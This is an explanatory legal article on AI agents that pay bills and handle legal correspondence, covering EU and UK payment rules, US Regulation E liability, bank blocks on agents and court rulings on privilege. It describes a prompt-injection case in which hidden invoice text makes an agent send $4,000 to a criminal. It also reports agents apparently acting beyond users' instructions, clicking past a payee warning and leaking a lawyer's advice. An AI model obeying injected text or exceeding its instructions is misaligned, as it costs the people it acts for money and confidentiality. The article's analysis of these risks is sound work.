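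Berryman is a payments practitioner, not a regulator, but this reading follows the wording closely. Labeling the payment differently wouldn't help. 3-D Secure, the system that carries authentication messages for online card payments, has a code for "other payment", but Berryman points out that this records only what the sender says the payment is. A standing mandate to the airline would still work and could suit someone who always flies with the same company, but Clara's agent is comparing dozens.

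The remaining option is a licensed payment-initiation provider, which sends the order to Clara's bank. The provider may not change the amount or the payee, and the bank still has to apply SCA unless an exemption covers the payment. A license therefore gives the agent a lawful connection to the account, but Clara's approval is still required.

Britain has a more promising version called variable recurring payments. The customer authenticates once and sets limits, such as a maximum per payment and per month, and the provider can then send payments within them. So far, regulators have required the largest banks to support this only for transfers between a customer's own accounts. The government now proposes a wider legal right of access, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments*. Variable recurring payments come closest to what Clara wants, but if she set a limit of 600 euros, the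 bank still wouldn't know which week she wants to travel.

### Does the agent's maker need a license?

Whether PSD2 regulates the company behind an agent depends on what the agent does. PSD2 exempts technical service providers, companies that support payments without holding the money, but the exemption does not cover payment-initiation or account-information services. A company whose cloud-based agent logs in to Clara's bank and sends a transfer at her request appears to be providing payment initiation. If the agent gathers her balances and transactions, the company may be providing account information, which also requires registration.

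The case for a license is weaker if the agent only enters Clara's card number at an airline's checkout, as a browser's autofill does. It is weaker still if she runs open-source software on her own laptop, because it is hard to identify anyone providing her with a service.

Companies that avoid licensing may still face liability. According to the legal blog The Fine Print (2026), the Payment Services Regulation makes technical service providers liable for direct financial damage, up to the value of the payment, if they fail to support SCA. This would clearly matter to a company that stores the keys or passkeys used for authentication, but it is less clear that it covers a company whose agent only fills in a form.

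### The new European Regulation

The EU's institutions reached political agreement on the Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its formal position on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to none. At the start of November 2026, the regulation still needed a second reading in Parliament, then signature and publication, so PSD2 still governs the payment for Clara's flight.

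The Regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication, and most of it will apply 21 months later. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* notes that the provisions on verifying payees will apply after 27 months. In April, Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) expected the main rules to apply in the first half of 2028, but this forecast assumed publication by early summer 2026. Publication in January 2027 would delay those rules until around November 2028.

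The Regulation defines merchant-initiated payments and requires stronger monitoring of transactions, in real time for instant transfers. Mondaq reports that it also links customers' refunds to a bank's failure to monitor. This may cause problems for agents, because a login from a cloud computer at 3 a.m. looks a lot like theft. Banks will have a financial reason to stop an agent's payments unless they can recognize the agent.

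To verify a payee, a bank compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account. Banks in the euro area already do this for credit transfers under a separate law. A mismatch warning protects Clara only if her agent shows it to her, and an agent working to finish the task might click past it.

### Britain's regulator

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises payment firms in Britain, committed in its March 2026 priorities to considering "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments" (quoted in Payment Expert, 2026). HM Treasury, the finance ministry, followed in July with its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* reports that the government accepts its rules predate AI and may not fully accommodate agents.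 The government asked for views on authentication, consent and liability in particular.

In October the FCA published *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA's planned framework covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

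The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is the fullest statement so far. The page, published on November 24, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what consents exist and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether it is appropriate to accept payments instructed by an agent, or from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities would follow.

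The FCA has neither approved nor banned agent payments. Each bank must decide for itself and remains responsible for complying with existing rules, even if another company supplied the AI. The regulator is firmer with technology companies. According to Albu, it warned that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorization, and that it will use its powers against unauthorized services if necessary.

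In separate guidance for consumers, the FCA describes several ways to delegate to an agent, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that consumers should find out what protection they have if a transaction goes wrong. This is sensible advice, but customers would struggle to follow it while the Treasury is still asking who should be liable.

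### New rules or better contracts

Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent and authorization, because strong customer authentication (SCA) was designed for payments that humans initiate and doesn't suit agents making several purchases for a consumer. The firm also wants a clear allocation of liability. An article in the newsletter Open Banker argues instead that regulators can extend the existing principles of identity, intent and liability. It proposes that one SCA check would link an agent to a verified user, and the agent could then pay without a new check for each transaction.

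PSD2 already allows a customer and a bank to agree by contract on spending limits for a card or other payment instrument. If Clara's bank gave her a virtual card with a 600-euro limit, the 640-euro payment would fail and nobody would have to argue about consent. The bank could also promise refunds when an agent exceeds recorded instructions, since PSD2 lets it treat consumers more generously than the law requires. Card networks are writing their own terms, and The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that all four global schemes have launched frameworks for agent purchases.

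But a contract can't waive SCA. The single check that Open Banker proposes would conflict with dynamic linking whenever no exemption applied, so it would need a rule change after all. Contracts and exemptions are probably enough for small bills, trusted payees and purchases that the user confirms. But while Clara is asleep, they don't let her agent buy a 540-euro ticket from an airline it has just found.

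A limited change could cover much of that gap. When the final bill for a card payment is unknown, as at a hotel, the technical standards already let the customer approve an amount to be blocked on the card, and the hotel can later charge less. A similar authentication code for Clara's flight could permit any price up to 600 euros. Leaving the payee open is riskier, because naming the payee prevents a thief from redirecting the money. Regulators could limit that risk by restricting such codes to licensed airlines and making them expire within a day or so.

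Britain may be able to make such a change sooner. The *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* confirms that the government will begin removing the SCA requirements from legislation so that the FCA can set its own, more flexible rules. In the EU, similar flexibility would have to fit within a Regulation whose text the Council has already adopted.

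## US bank accounts: shared passwords, blocked agents and who bears the loss

Ruth's American bank doesn't have to run the two-factor check that protects her cousin Clara, because US law has no general equivalent of strong customer authentication. US law allocates losses mainly according to who started a transfer and how that person got into the account. The rules are in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 (EFTA) and Regulation E, which implements it. They cover debit cards, online transfers and payment apps, but only for accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Other law governs business accounts.

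### When a transfer is unauthorized

Regulation E, written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines an unauthorized transfer in section 1005.2(m) as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. If a thief empties an account with a stolen card, the transfer clearly meets this definition.

A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized, however, if the consumer "furnished" an access device to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorized. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, access devices include debit cards, PINs and other means a consumer may use to start a transfer. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) expressly adds usernames and passwords.

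An official comment on the regulation covers helpers who exceed their permission. If Ruth gives her nephew Tom her debit card and PIN so that he can withdraw $180, and he withdraws $1,000, she is "fully liable" for the $1,000. She can try to recover the money from Tom, but the bank owes her nothing. She also remains liable for any later withdrawals he makes until she tells the bank that he no longer has her permission, even if she has already told him to stop.

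This is harsher than the ordinary rule of apparent authority, because handing over the card makes Ruth liable whatever the bank believed. The rule is probably set this way because Ruth can choose whom to trust, while a bank can't see a family's private arrangements.

Credit cards fall under a different statute, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50 but treats use with apparent authority as authorized. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and, by his account, told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held the cardholder liable. A user who gives an agent access to a saved credit card could similarly be liable for charges above the limit they set.

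Furnishing has to be voluntary, though. In *Ognibene v. Citibank* (1981), a man posing as a repairman at a cash machine watched a customer enter his code, then borrowed his card to "test" the machine and withdrew $400. A New York court ordered the bank to refund the money because the customer had lent the card but never furnished the code. The CFPB likewise says in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that a customer whom a fraudster tricks into revealing a password has not furnished it.

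If a transfer is unauthorized, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets out these limits:

| When the customer reports | The most she can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft of her card or password | $50 |
| After those two business days | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorized transfer | No cap on transfers made after the 60 days |

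Suppose Ruth learns on Monday that a thief has her password. The thief takes $300 on Tuesday and $3,700 on Friday, and she calls the bank on Saturday. She owes at most $500, and no more than $50 unless the bank can show that a call by Wednesday would have prevented Friday's transfer. If she also ignores her statement and the thief takes another $6,000 on day 70, she could owe all of that too, if the bank can show that an earlier report would have stopped it. The bank must give her more time to report if she had extenuating circumstances, such as a long hospital stay.

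Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. The CFPB gives the example of a customer who writes her PIN on her card, a mistake that could leave a European customer bearing the whole loss. American law therefore gives more protection than European law to someone who is careless with a password, but less to someone who deliberately shares one.

### Whether software can be the "person"

The exception for furnished passwords may apply to an AI agent even though a program is not a "person" under Regulation E, which defines the term as a natural person or an organization, such as a company or a trust. Ruth could therefore lose her protection when her agent makes a mistake.

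The main definition weakens this argument because it also uses the word "person". A transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is merely a tool and no other person was involved, Ruth initiated the transfer herself. That would match UETA's approach to software.

The other possible initiator of the transfer is the company that runs the agent. A company is a person under Regulation E, and a user of a cloud-based agent has usually given her password to the company's system. On this reading, the company initiated the transfer using an access device that Ruth furnished, and under the comment she is fully liable until she notifies the bank.

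So Ruth bears the cost of an ordinary mistake on either reading. She might do better by arguing that the comment was written for helpers whose honesty a customer can judge, such as family members and co-workers, and that a court shouldn't extend it to a technology company whose software she can't inspect. Courts often read consumer statutes in the consumer's favor. But the comment mentions those helpers only as examples ("a person (such as a family member or co-worker)"), and the exception in the regulation itself isn't limited to them.

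The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), which followed a two-day symposium in fall 2025 with banks, card networks, AI developers, regulators and consumer advocates. The association said that EFTA's limits on liability "may not apply when agents are involved", and that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. Banks benefit from this reading, but it follows the regulation's wording closely.

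### A $400 payment that becomes $4,000

Suppose Ruth tells her agent to pay her physiotherapist $400, but it logs in with her password and sends $4,000. Who bears the loss depends on what went wrong.

**A plain error.** The agent misreads a decimal point. If Tom had done this, it would be settled that Ruth had no claim on the bank. No court appears to have decided the question for an AI agent, but she would probably lose for the reasons above. Regulation E also requires banks to correct an "incorrect" transfer, but that is unlikely to help her because the bank sent the amount it was told to send. Ruth would also struggle to show that she received no benefit, since $400 of the transfer paid a bill she owed.

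Ruth may still recover the other $3,600. Someone who receives money by mistake generally has to return it, and a physiotherapist with a practice to run will probably do so. Ruth may also have a claim under general law against the company that made the agent.

**A password stolen from the agent's maker.** Hackers break into the company's servers, find Ruth's password and send $4,000 to themselves. This is the clearest case in Ruth's favor. In its FAQs, the CFPB describes a customer who shares her login details with a merchant or lender. A hacker steals them from that company and makes a transfer, which the CFPB classifies as unauthorized. Ruth furnished her password to the agent's maker, not to the hackers. She owes $50 if she reports the theft promptly. The FAQs are guidance without the force of a regulation, but on this point they apply the definition straightforwardly.

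**Ruth has already told her bank to stop the agent.** She calls on Monday to say that it may no longer make transfers. On Wednesday it uses the saved password to send $4,000 to the wrong account. If a human helper did this, the transfer would be unauthorized, and Ruth would owe nothing because customers can be liable only for unauthorized transfers made before they notify the bank. She can give notice in person, by phone or in writing. It takes effect once she has done what is reasonably necessary to inform the bank, even if no particular employee receives the message.

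The same result should follow if the company behind the agent counts as the person who made the transfer. It is less certain if the agent counts as Ruth's tool, because the regulation covers notice about another person, not about a customer's own software. Even then, a court would probably be reluctant to hold her liable after she had clearly warned the bank. She should also change her password. Switching the agent off in its own app doesn't count as notice to the bank.

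In a **prompt injection**, a criminal hides text in a web page or an invoice that tells any agent reading it to send $4,000 to the criminal's account. Ruth's agent reads the text and sends the money, though the criminal never learns her password.

In another of the CFPB's examples, a fraudster hacks into a customer's phone and uses its mobile wallet to take money. The CFPB treats that transfer as unauthorized even though the customer set up the wallet willingly. Ruth can argue that the criminal took control of her agent in the same way and so initiated the transfer.

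The bank can reply that Ruth gave her password to the agent that sent the instruction, and that the agent exceeded its authority. It can also compare the case to an ordinary scam, in which a fraudster persuades a customer to send money herself. Regulation E generally doesn't protect that customer, because she initiated the transfer. If the agent is Ruth's tool, deceiving it may be legally the same as deceiving her.

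The answer may depend on how the attack worked. Hidden text that makes the agent abandon Ruth's task and empty her account looks more like the hacked phone, while a convincing invoice for physiotherapy she never had looks more like a scam, since it might have fooled Ruth too. But many attacks will fall between these two cases.

Whatever the cause, the bank must investigate promptly once Ruth reports an error. According to the CFPB, it can't insist that she contact the payee first, and it can't wait for her to send more documents. In a 2019 enforcement action, the CFPB found that an institution had acted unreasonably by summarily rejecting disputes from customers who had paid the same merchant before. A bank that rejected every dispute from customers whose agent had once logged in would risk a similar finding, because a hacker might have taken the money.

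### The blocks of October 2026

Federal regulators gave banks little direction on these issues, and the banks made their own policies. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* on September 24 that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach.

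Early in October, Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank was building tools to deal with agents, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). He said the bank would not admit "just any outside agent" because the risk to the bank and its clients was too great. The article also reports that Richard Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, said his company was already blocking unauthorized agents.

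On October 22, the news site Axios reported that some agents had attempted actions inside bank accounts, apparently independently of their users' instructions. The next day, two people familiar with the situation confirmed that major banks had been blocking outside agents. In late October, JPMorgan blocked external AI that used customers' login credentials, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the magazine Wired. PNC, another large bank, restricted transfers and payments by unauthorized agents.

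The public evidence of rogue agents is thin. The Axios report relied on unnamed sources, and an action that "appeared" independent could have been a misreading, a prompt injection or a reasonable attempt to follow a vague instruction such as Ruth's. A person familiar with Morgan Stanley said the bank had seen no unauthorized or rogue agents, but it had blocked outside agents from its platforms and so had little opportunity to see how they would behave. Wurster said Schwab blocked "not many" agents each day, which he attributed to customers not using them for their finances. We can't infer from these reports how often an agent with full access to an account makes a serious mistake.

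A banking-industry source also told reporters that transfers can't be deemed unauthorized if the customer shared her credentials. That is true when a human helper exceeds his instructions, and probably true when an agent makes a plain error. But it is false when a hacker steals the password from the agent's maker, or when a helper makes transfers after the customer has told the bank to stop that helper.

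### The November terms

Blocking works only when a bank can recognize an agent. Banks also changed their contracts to deal with the agents that get through.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) describes new terms that took effect on November 24. The bank may treat requests made through a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, who is responsible for managing the tool's access. The bank may also restrict or block certain tools. By using a tool, the customer authorizes the bank to share the information the tool needs, and the tool provider's privacy terms then apply to that information.

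The Korea Daily also reports that customers are liable even if the agent misinterprets instructions or exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection law applies. The bank also says it has no separate duty to check whether an agent's instruction is valid or permitted by the customer. Citibank revised its terms to treat agents' transactions as approved by the customer, while Bank of America warned customers not to give their login details to AI systems.

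The terms build on rules that Wells Fargo already had for human helpers. Its May 2026 agreement treats everything a customer's delegate does as authorized by the customer, including transactions she "did not want or intend", until she has told the bank and it has had a reasonable opportunity to act. The November summary extends her responsibility to what delegates do through the bank's own AI tools.

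On December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were looking more closely at how banks assign liability for agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly making customers bear losses caused by agents. The examination doesn't mean the banks' terms are unlawful, and much of what those terms do may be lawful.

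### Whether the terms hold up

A contract can't waive the rights that EFTA gives consumers (15 USC 1693l). The CFPB says an agreement trying to restrict those rights is itself a violation. The official comments on Regulation E's liability limits, quoted in BankersOnline's *Does the bank's EFT disclosure supersede Regulation E?*, also bar agreements from making a consumer liable for more of an unauthorized transfer than the regulation allows.

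These rules protect only the rights that Ruth already has. If her agent sends $4,000 by mistake, Regulation E probably leaves the loss with her, so a contract that does the same takes away none of her rights. But the contract can't make her pay the full $4,000 if a hacker stole the password from the agent's maker. Wells Fargo's exception for statutory protections should keep the terms from being void on their face, but customers would still have to work out when it applies.

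The waiting period is more doubtful. Under Regulation E, the exception for a furnished password ends once the customer notifies the bank, and the bank gets no extra time to act. If an agent made an unauthorized transfer of $4,000 an hour after Ruth's call, Wells Fargo couldn't rely on its "reasonable opportunity" clause to keep her liable. The May agreement allows for this in a parenthesis, "unless otherwise provided by law or regulation".

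Under 15 USC 1693g(b), when a dispute over an unauthorized transfer reaches court, the bank must prove that the transfer was authorized or that the conditions for holding the customer liable were met. A bank that chooses not to check an agent's instructions before paying must still prove this afterwards, and it can't substitute a contract term declaring every agent's payment authorized for evidence.

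The same reasoning applies if a bank demands that a customer prove she had revoked an agent's access. She has to be able to say when and how she notified the bank, and it would be sensible to keep a copy of the message. But Regulation E lets her give notice by phone and doesn't require a certificate from the agent's maker. A term that denied her a refund without such a certificate would very likely be an unlawful waiver, because it would add a condition the law doesn't impose and shift the burden of proof to her.

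However, the bank may be able to meet its burden of proof fairly easily. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), on a November conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorized. This may not matter if the agent simply made a mistake, because the bank only needs to show that Ruth furnished the password to whoever made the transfer. It matters much more if Ruth says that a hacker made the transfer, because the records that could distinguish the hacker's login from the agent's may belong to the agent's maker.

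Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. Courts could still take years to settle the legal questions. Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration and bars class actions, and arbitrators' decisions rarely create precedents. A customer's promise to arbitrate doesn't bind regulators, who could also object to terms that are technically valid but lead customers to give up good claims.

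### The open-banking rule

A safer connection, one that doesn't use the customer's password, would avoid many of these disputes. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to obtain their financial data from their bank, subject to CFPB rules. The agency issued those rules in October 2024. They would have required banks to share data, free of charge, with companies that a customer had authorized, through a dedicated connection of this kind.

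Banks sued the same day. The CFPB, under new leadership, asked the court to strike down the rule, then decided to rewrite it. In August 2025, it asked for comments on fees, security and who may act as a consumer's representative. On October 29, 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finished reconsidering it. Unless the CFPB has since finished, banks have no enforceable duty to share data under the rule.

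Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a "consumer" includes an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. If this definition covers any company the customer authorizes, the maker of an AI agent could request Ruth's transactions in her place. But if it covers only someone who owes her fiduciary duties, most makers would have to accept those duties or lose the right of access.

Even the 2024 rule would have solved only part of the problem. It mainly covered information, including the account details needed to set up a payment, and gave agents no general right to log in and move money. A bank could have complied with it and still blocked every agent that tried to pay the physiotherapist.

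### The dispute between banks and agent makers

Banks have a good argument that they shouldn't insure software they didn't choose and can't inspect. If they had to refund every agent's mistake, the companies making agents would have less reason to prevent those mistakes. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, has argued that AI developers should bear responsibility for accidents too. That is a fair criticism of the agent makers, but it is also an argument against any contract that leaves the whole loss with the customer.

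Banks will have to deal with the complaints in any case. The Consumer Bankers Association expects many customers to ask their bank for help and compensation when an agent goes wrong, and warns that a surge in transactions would bring a similar surge in inquiries.

Customers and agent makers can reply that people share passwords partly because banks offer few other ways to delegate. If a bank blocks agents that log in with a customer's password and offers no way to grant them limited access, it protects Ruth from mistakes by denying her the agent's help. Whether the bank is entitled to do this is a separate question, as is whether an agent that evades the block breaks computer-access law.

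Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, Daniela Hawkins of the consultancy Capco warns that customers may start opening their AI agent instead of their bank's app. Wurster said Schwab wanted control over "authentication and the experience", and only authentication is clearly about security. Banks have faced this kind of competition before. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* describes how, when customers moved their investments to Schwab and Fidelity, banks bought brokerages. By 2000, more than a dozen of the 20 largest US bank holding companies had one.

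The security concern can still be valid even though banks have a commercial motive. Blocking agents that log in with a customer's password is easy to defend while nobody knows how often those agents make mistakes. It is harder to defend if the bank also refuses agents that use a limited credential, or admits only its own agents.

The case for making customers pay for every mistake is weaker. The Consumer Bankers Association itself credits EFTA's limits on customers' liability with giving people the confidence to move from cash and checks to electronic payments. Ruth can choose her agent, but she can't test how it handles decimal points, and the mistake could cost her several months' rent. Agent makers know more than customers do about their products' errors and can spread the cost across millions of users.

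The association doubts that Congress or regulators will act soon and suggests private rules that would bind banks, merchants and developers. Card networks already promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorized transactions, which is more than federal law requires, and Regulation E lets a bank agree by contract to bear more of the loss. But the association warns that agents looking for lower fees may send payments through new systems, such as those based on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value), where customers may have fewer protections.

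Robinhood, an online brokerage, instead offers accounts for agents that keep money separate from the customer's other funds, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Customers can set hard spending limits and shut the agent off with one tap. Robinhood's terms still make the user assume "all risk" for the agent's orders, so the contract protects users no better than the banks' contracts do. But if Ruth's bank offered an account like this and she kept $500 in it, the $4,000 payment would fail.

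## Legal correspondence: confidentiality, deadlines and acts that bind

If Ruth's agent sends the insurer her lawyer's doubts about the claim, she can't make them confidential again, whereas a physiotherapist who receives $4,000 by mistake can send most of it back. Legal mail also contains offers and deadlines, so an agent can harm her by replying or by doing nothing.

### Privilege and work product

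Two US doctrines let people keep legal papers from their opponents. The first is attorney-client privilege. Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, lists its three elements in *United States v. Heppner*. The communication must be between a client and a lawyer, they must intend it to be confidential and keep it confidential, and its purpose must be to obtain or provide legal advice. The privilege belongs to the client, who generally loses it by voluntarily showing the communication to an outsider. It covers what Ruth told her lawyer but not the underlying facts, so she still has to answer if the insurer's lawyer asks whether she was speeding.

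The second doctrine protects work product. In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) covers documents that a party, or someone acting for the party, prepares in anticipation of litigation. An opponent can still obtain some of this material by showing that they substantially need it and have no other reasonable way to get the equivalent, but courts protect lawyers' opinions much more strongly. Work-product protection is also harder to lose. Ruth could usually show the documents to a friend without losing it, but not to an opponent or to someone likely to pass them to one.

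Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection both cover a letter in which Ruth's lawyer warns her that a jury might blame her for a third of the accident. The symptom diary she keeps for the claim probably has only work-product protection, and her physiotherapy bills have neither.

### Heppner's 31 documents

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude in 2025 to write reports on how he might defend himself. He had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation. He had lawyers, but they hadn't told him to use Claude. When FBI agents searched his home in November, they seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege because he had typed in information they gave him, made the documents in order to talk to them, and later shared the contents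 with them.

Rakoff ruled against him on February 10, 2026, and published his reasons a week later. The claim of privilege failed simply because Claude is not a lawyer. Some commentators had argued that typing a prompt is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. Rakoff replied that using a word processor isn't privileged in itself either, and that every recognized privilege depends on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client.

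Rakoff also found that the exchanges weren't confidential, relying heavily on Anthropic's privacy policy. Under that policy, the company collected users' prompts and Claude's responses, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena. In his view, nobody who had agreed to this could reasonably expect confidentiality.

The purpose of the exchanges was a closer question. Heppner said he meant to discuss the results with his lawyers, but Rakoff asked whether he had sought legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. If his lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a trained professional working as their agent, and the privilege can cover such a professional's help. But Heppner had acted on his own, and sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards couldn't make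 them privileged.

The work-product claim failed because the lawyers hadn't asked for the documents and the documents didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner made them. Rakoff disagreed with an earlier decision from his court that protected a party's own preparations. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), called this part of the ruling surprising.

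The most worrying passage for someone with an agent is a footnote in which Rakoff wrote that even if some of what Heppner typed in was privileged, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. Heppner chose what to type, whereas Ruth gave her agent a mailbox containing every letter her lawyer has sent.

### Later rulings on work product

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Patti (2026) refused to make Sohyon Warner, who was suing without a lawyer, hand over all her material on the use of AI tools in the case. The defendants had asked after the deadline, so his views on AI were only an alternative ground for refusing. He held that Warner could claim work-product protection for her own preparations, and that she hadn't waived it by using ChatGPT, because such programs are "tools,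 not persons" and using them doesn't disclose the material to an adversary.

In the Colorado case *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) gave fuller reasons. Some federal courts once protected only lawyers' preparations, but in 1970 the drafters of the federal rules extended the protection to preparations by the parties themselves. She distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal and because he had acted apart from his lawyer, whereas a self-represented person is both party and advocate. She also pointed out that Google can access its users' email, and doubted that everyone with a Gmail account has therefore given up confidentiality. In June, in the New York state case *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) adopted this reasoning and quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts.

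Ruth has a lawyer, so two other rulings are closer to her position. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a Texas judge read a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations in private and held that most were protected. But the judge ordered the plaintiff to disclose any material from the other side that it had put into ChatGPT. The *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) reports that in October a federal court in Florida held that work-product protection can cover material a party prepares with AI, even if no lawyer directed it. The court refused to protect all of the defendant's AI conversations as a class, so the defendant must show, document by document, that it prepared them for litigation.

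The trend in civil cases therefore favors Ruth, but only on work product. Patti himself cited the ordinary rule that showing confidential material to a third party waives attorney-client privilege. If a court followed Rakoff on waiver, the lawyer's letter about the accident would probably still be protected as work product. A letter about Ruth's taxes or her mother's will would not have that protection, because nobody wrote it for litigation.

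### Translator or adviser

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree that Heppner should have lost, since he would have had no privilege if he had searched Google for defense strategies or asked a knowledgeable friend. But they object to Rakoff's reliance on the privacy policy. A client who doesn't speak English can bring a human interpreter to a meeting with her lawyer and keep the privilege, but on Rakoff's reasoning she might lose it by using an AI translator whose terms allow the provider to collect data. Interpreters for legal work charge $50 to $150 an hour, so the rule would hurt poorer clients most.

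They also find the opinion inconsistent because it treats Claude as software when deciding whether a professional relationship existed, but as a third party when deciding whether Heppner kept his communications confidential. A Harvard Law Review commentary, reported in Nelson Mullins' *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*, similarly notes that courts don't ask whether using Gmail to contact a lawyer defeats privilege.

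The reply is that a translator carries messages between client and lawyer, while Heppner was using Claude for its own answers and not to reach anyone else. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the privilege ruling and makes this point in its title. *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which Rakoff cites, also supports the distinction. The appeals court compared an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's affairs to an interpreter, and extended the privilege to that help. But it withheld the privilege where the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's.

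Both sides are partly right, and an agent can go from translating to advising within a minute. If Ruth asks it to put her lawyer's letter into plain English, it is doing a translator's job, and it would be harsh for the letter to lose privilege because of terms she never read. If she then asks whether she should follow the advice, she is consulting the agent.

Ruth can reduce the risk by asking her lawyer to choose the tool and tell her, in writing, what to use it for. That would at least fit the exception Rakoff left open. Reed Smith's *Think Before You Prompt* makes a similar case for tools that companies run for their own legal work, but acknowledges that nobody has tested these theories.

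### When access counts as disclosure

Those disputes all concerned people chatting with a program, but on December 2, 2026, a court considered an agent that could open files on its own. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that Airbnb is suing Alan Tillman, who has no lawyer, over a trademark. Airbnb had given him confidential documents under a protective order, a court order that limits what the recipient may do with them. Anyone who intended to "submit" the documents to an AI tool first had to certify in writing that the tool was secure, that no unauthorized person could see the documents and that the recipient could delete them.

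Tillman kept the files on his own hard drive and let OpenAI's Codex, an agent running on his computer, open the folder. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving the program access to the files counted as submitting them. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay the company's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had written with its help.

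The decision interprets one clause, and Tillman had conceded that the program reviewed an expert's report. A court might rule differently if an agent had access to a folder but never opened it. Still, the reasoning applies well to a mailbox. If Ruth receives the insurer's confidential documents under a similar order, she could breach the order merely by leaving her agent connected to her mailbox.

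She might also be unable to give the certificate. Tillman told Airbnb that he could erase his own copies but couldn't vouch for the provider's backups. Dominguez Braswell wrote a stricter clause into the order in Morgan's case, requiring the AI provider's contract to forbid training on the documents and guarantee deletion on request. She recognized that this rules out most cheap consumer tools and puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

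An agent can also reveal confidential advice simply by quoting the lawyer's letter in a reply to the insurer. Because the insurer is the adversary, this threatens both protections. Courts often forgive an accidental disclosure if the client took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. It is an open question whether a client who lets an agent read and answer all her mail has taken reasonable steps.

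### Admissions and settlements

Suppose the insurer's claims adjuster writes to ask how Ruth is feeling, and her agent replies, "Much better, thanks!" The insurer will want to show that reply to a jury if Ruth claims for continuing pain. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can't use the hearsay rule to keep out her own statements when an opponent offers them. Another rule generally keeps out statements made in settlement negotiations when they're offered to prove or disprove the disputed claim, but it may not cover a friendly exchange before negotiations begin. Ruth can testify that she didn't write the message, but a court that regards the agent as her tool would probably still let the jury see it.

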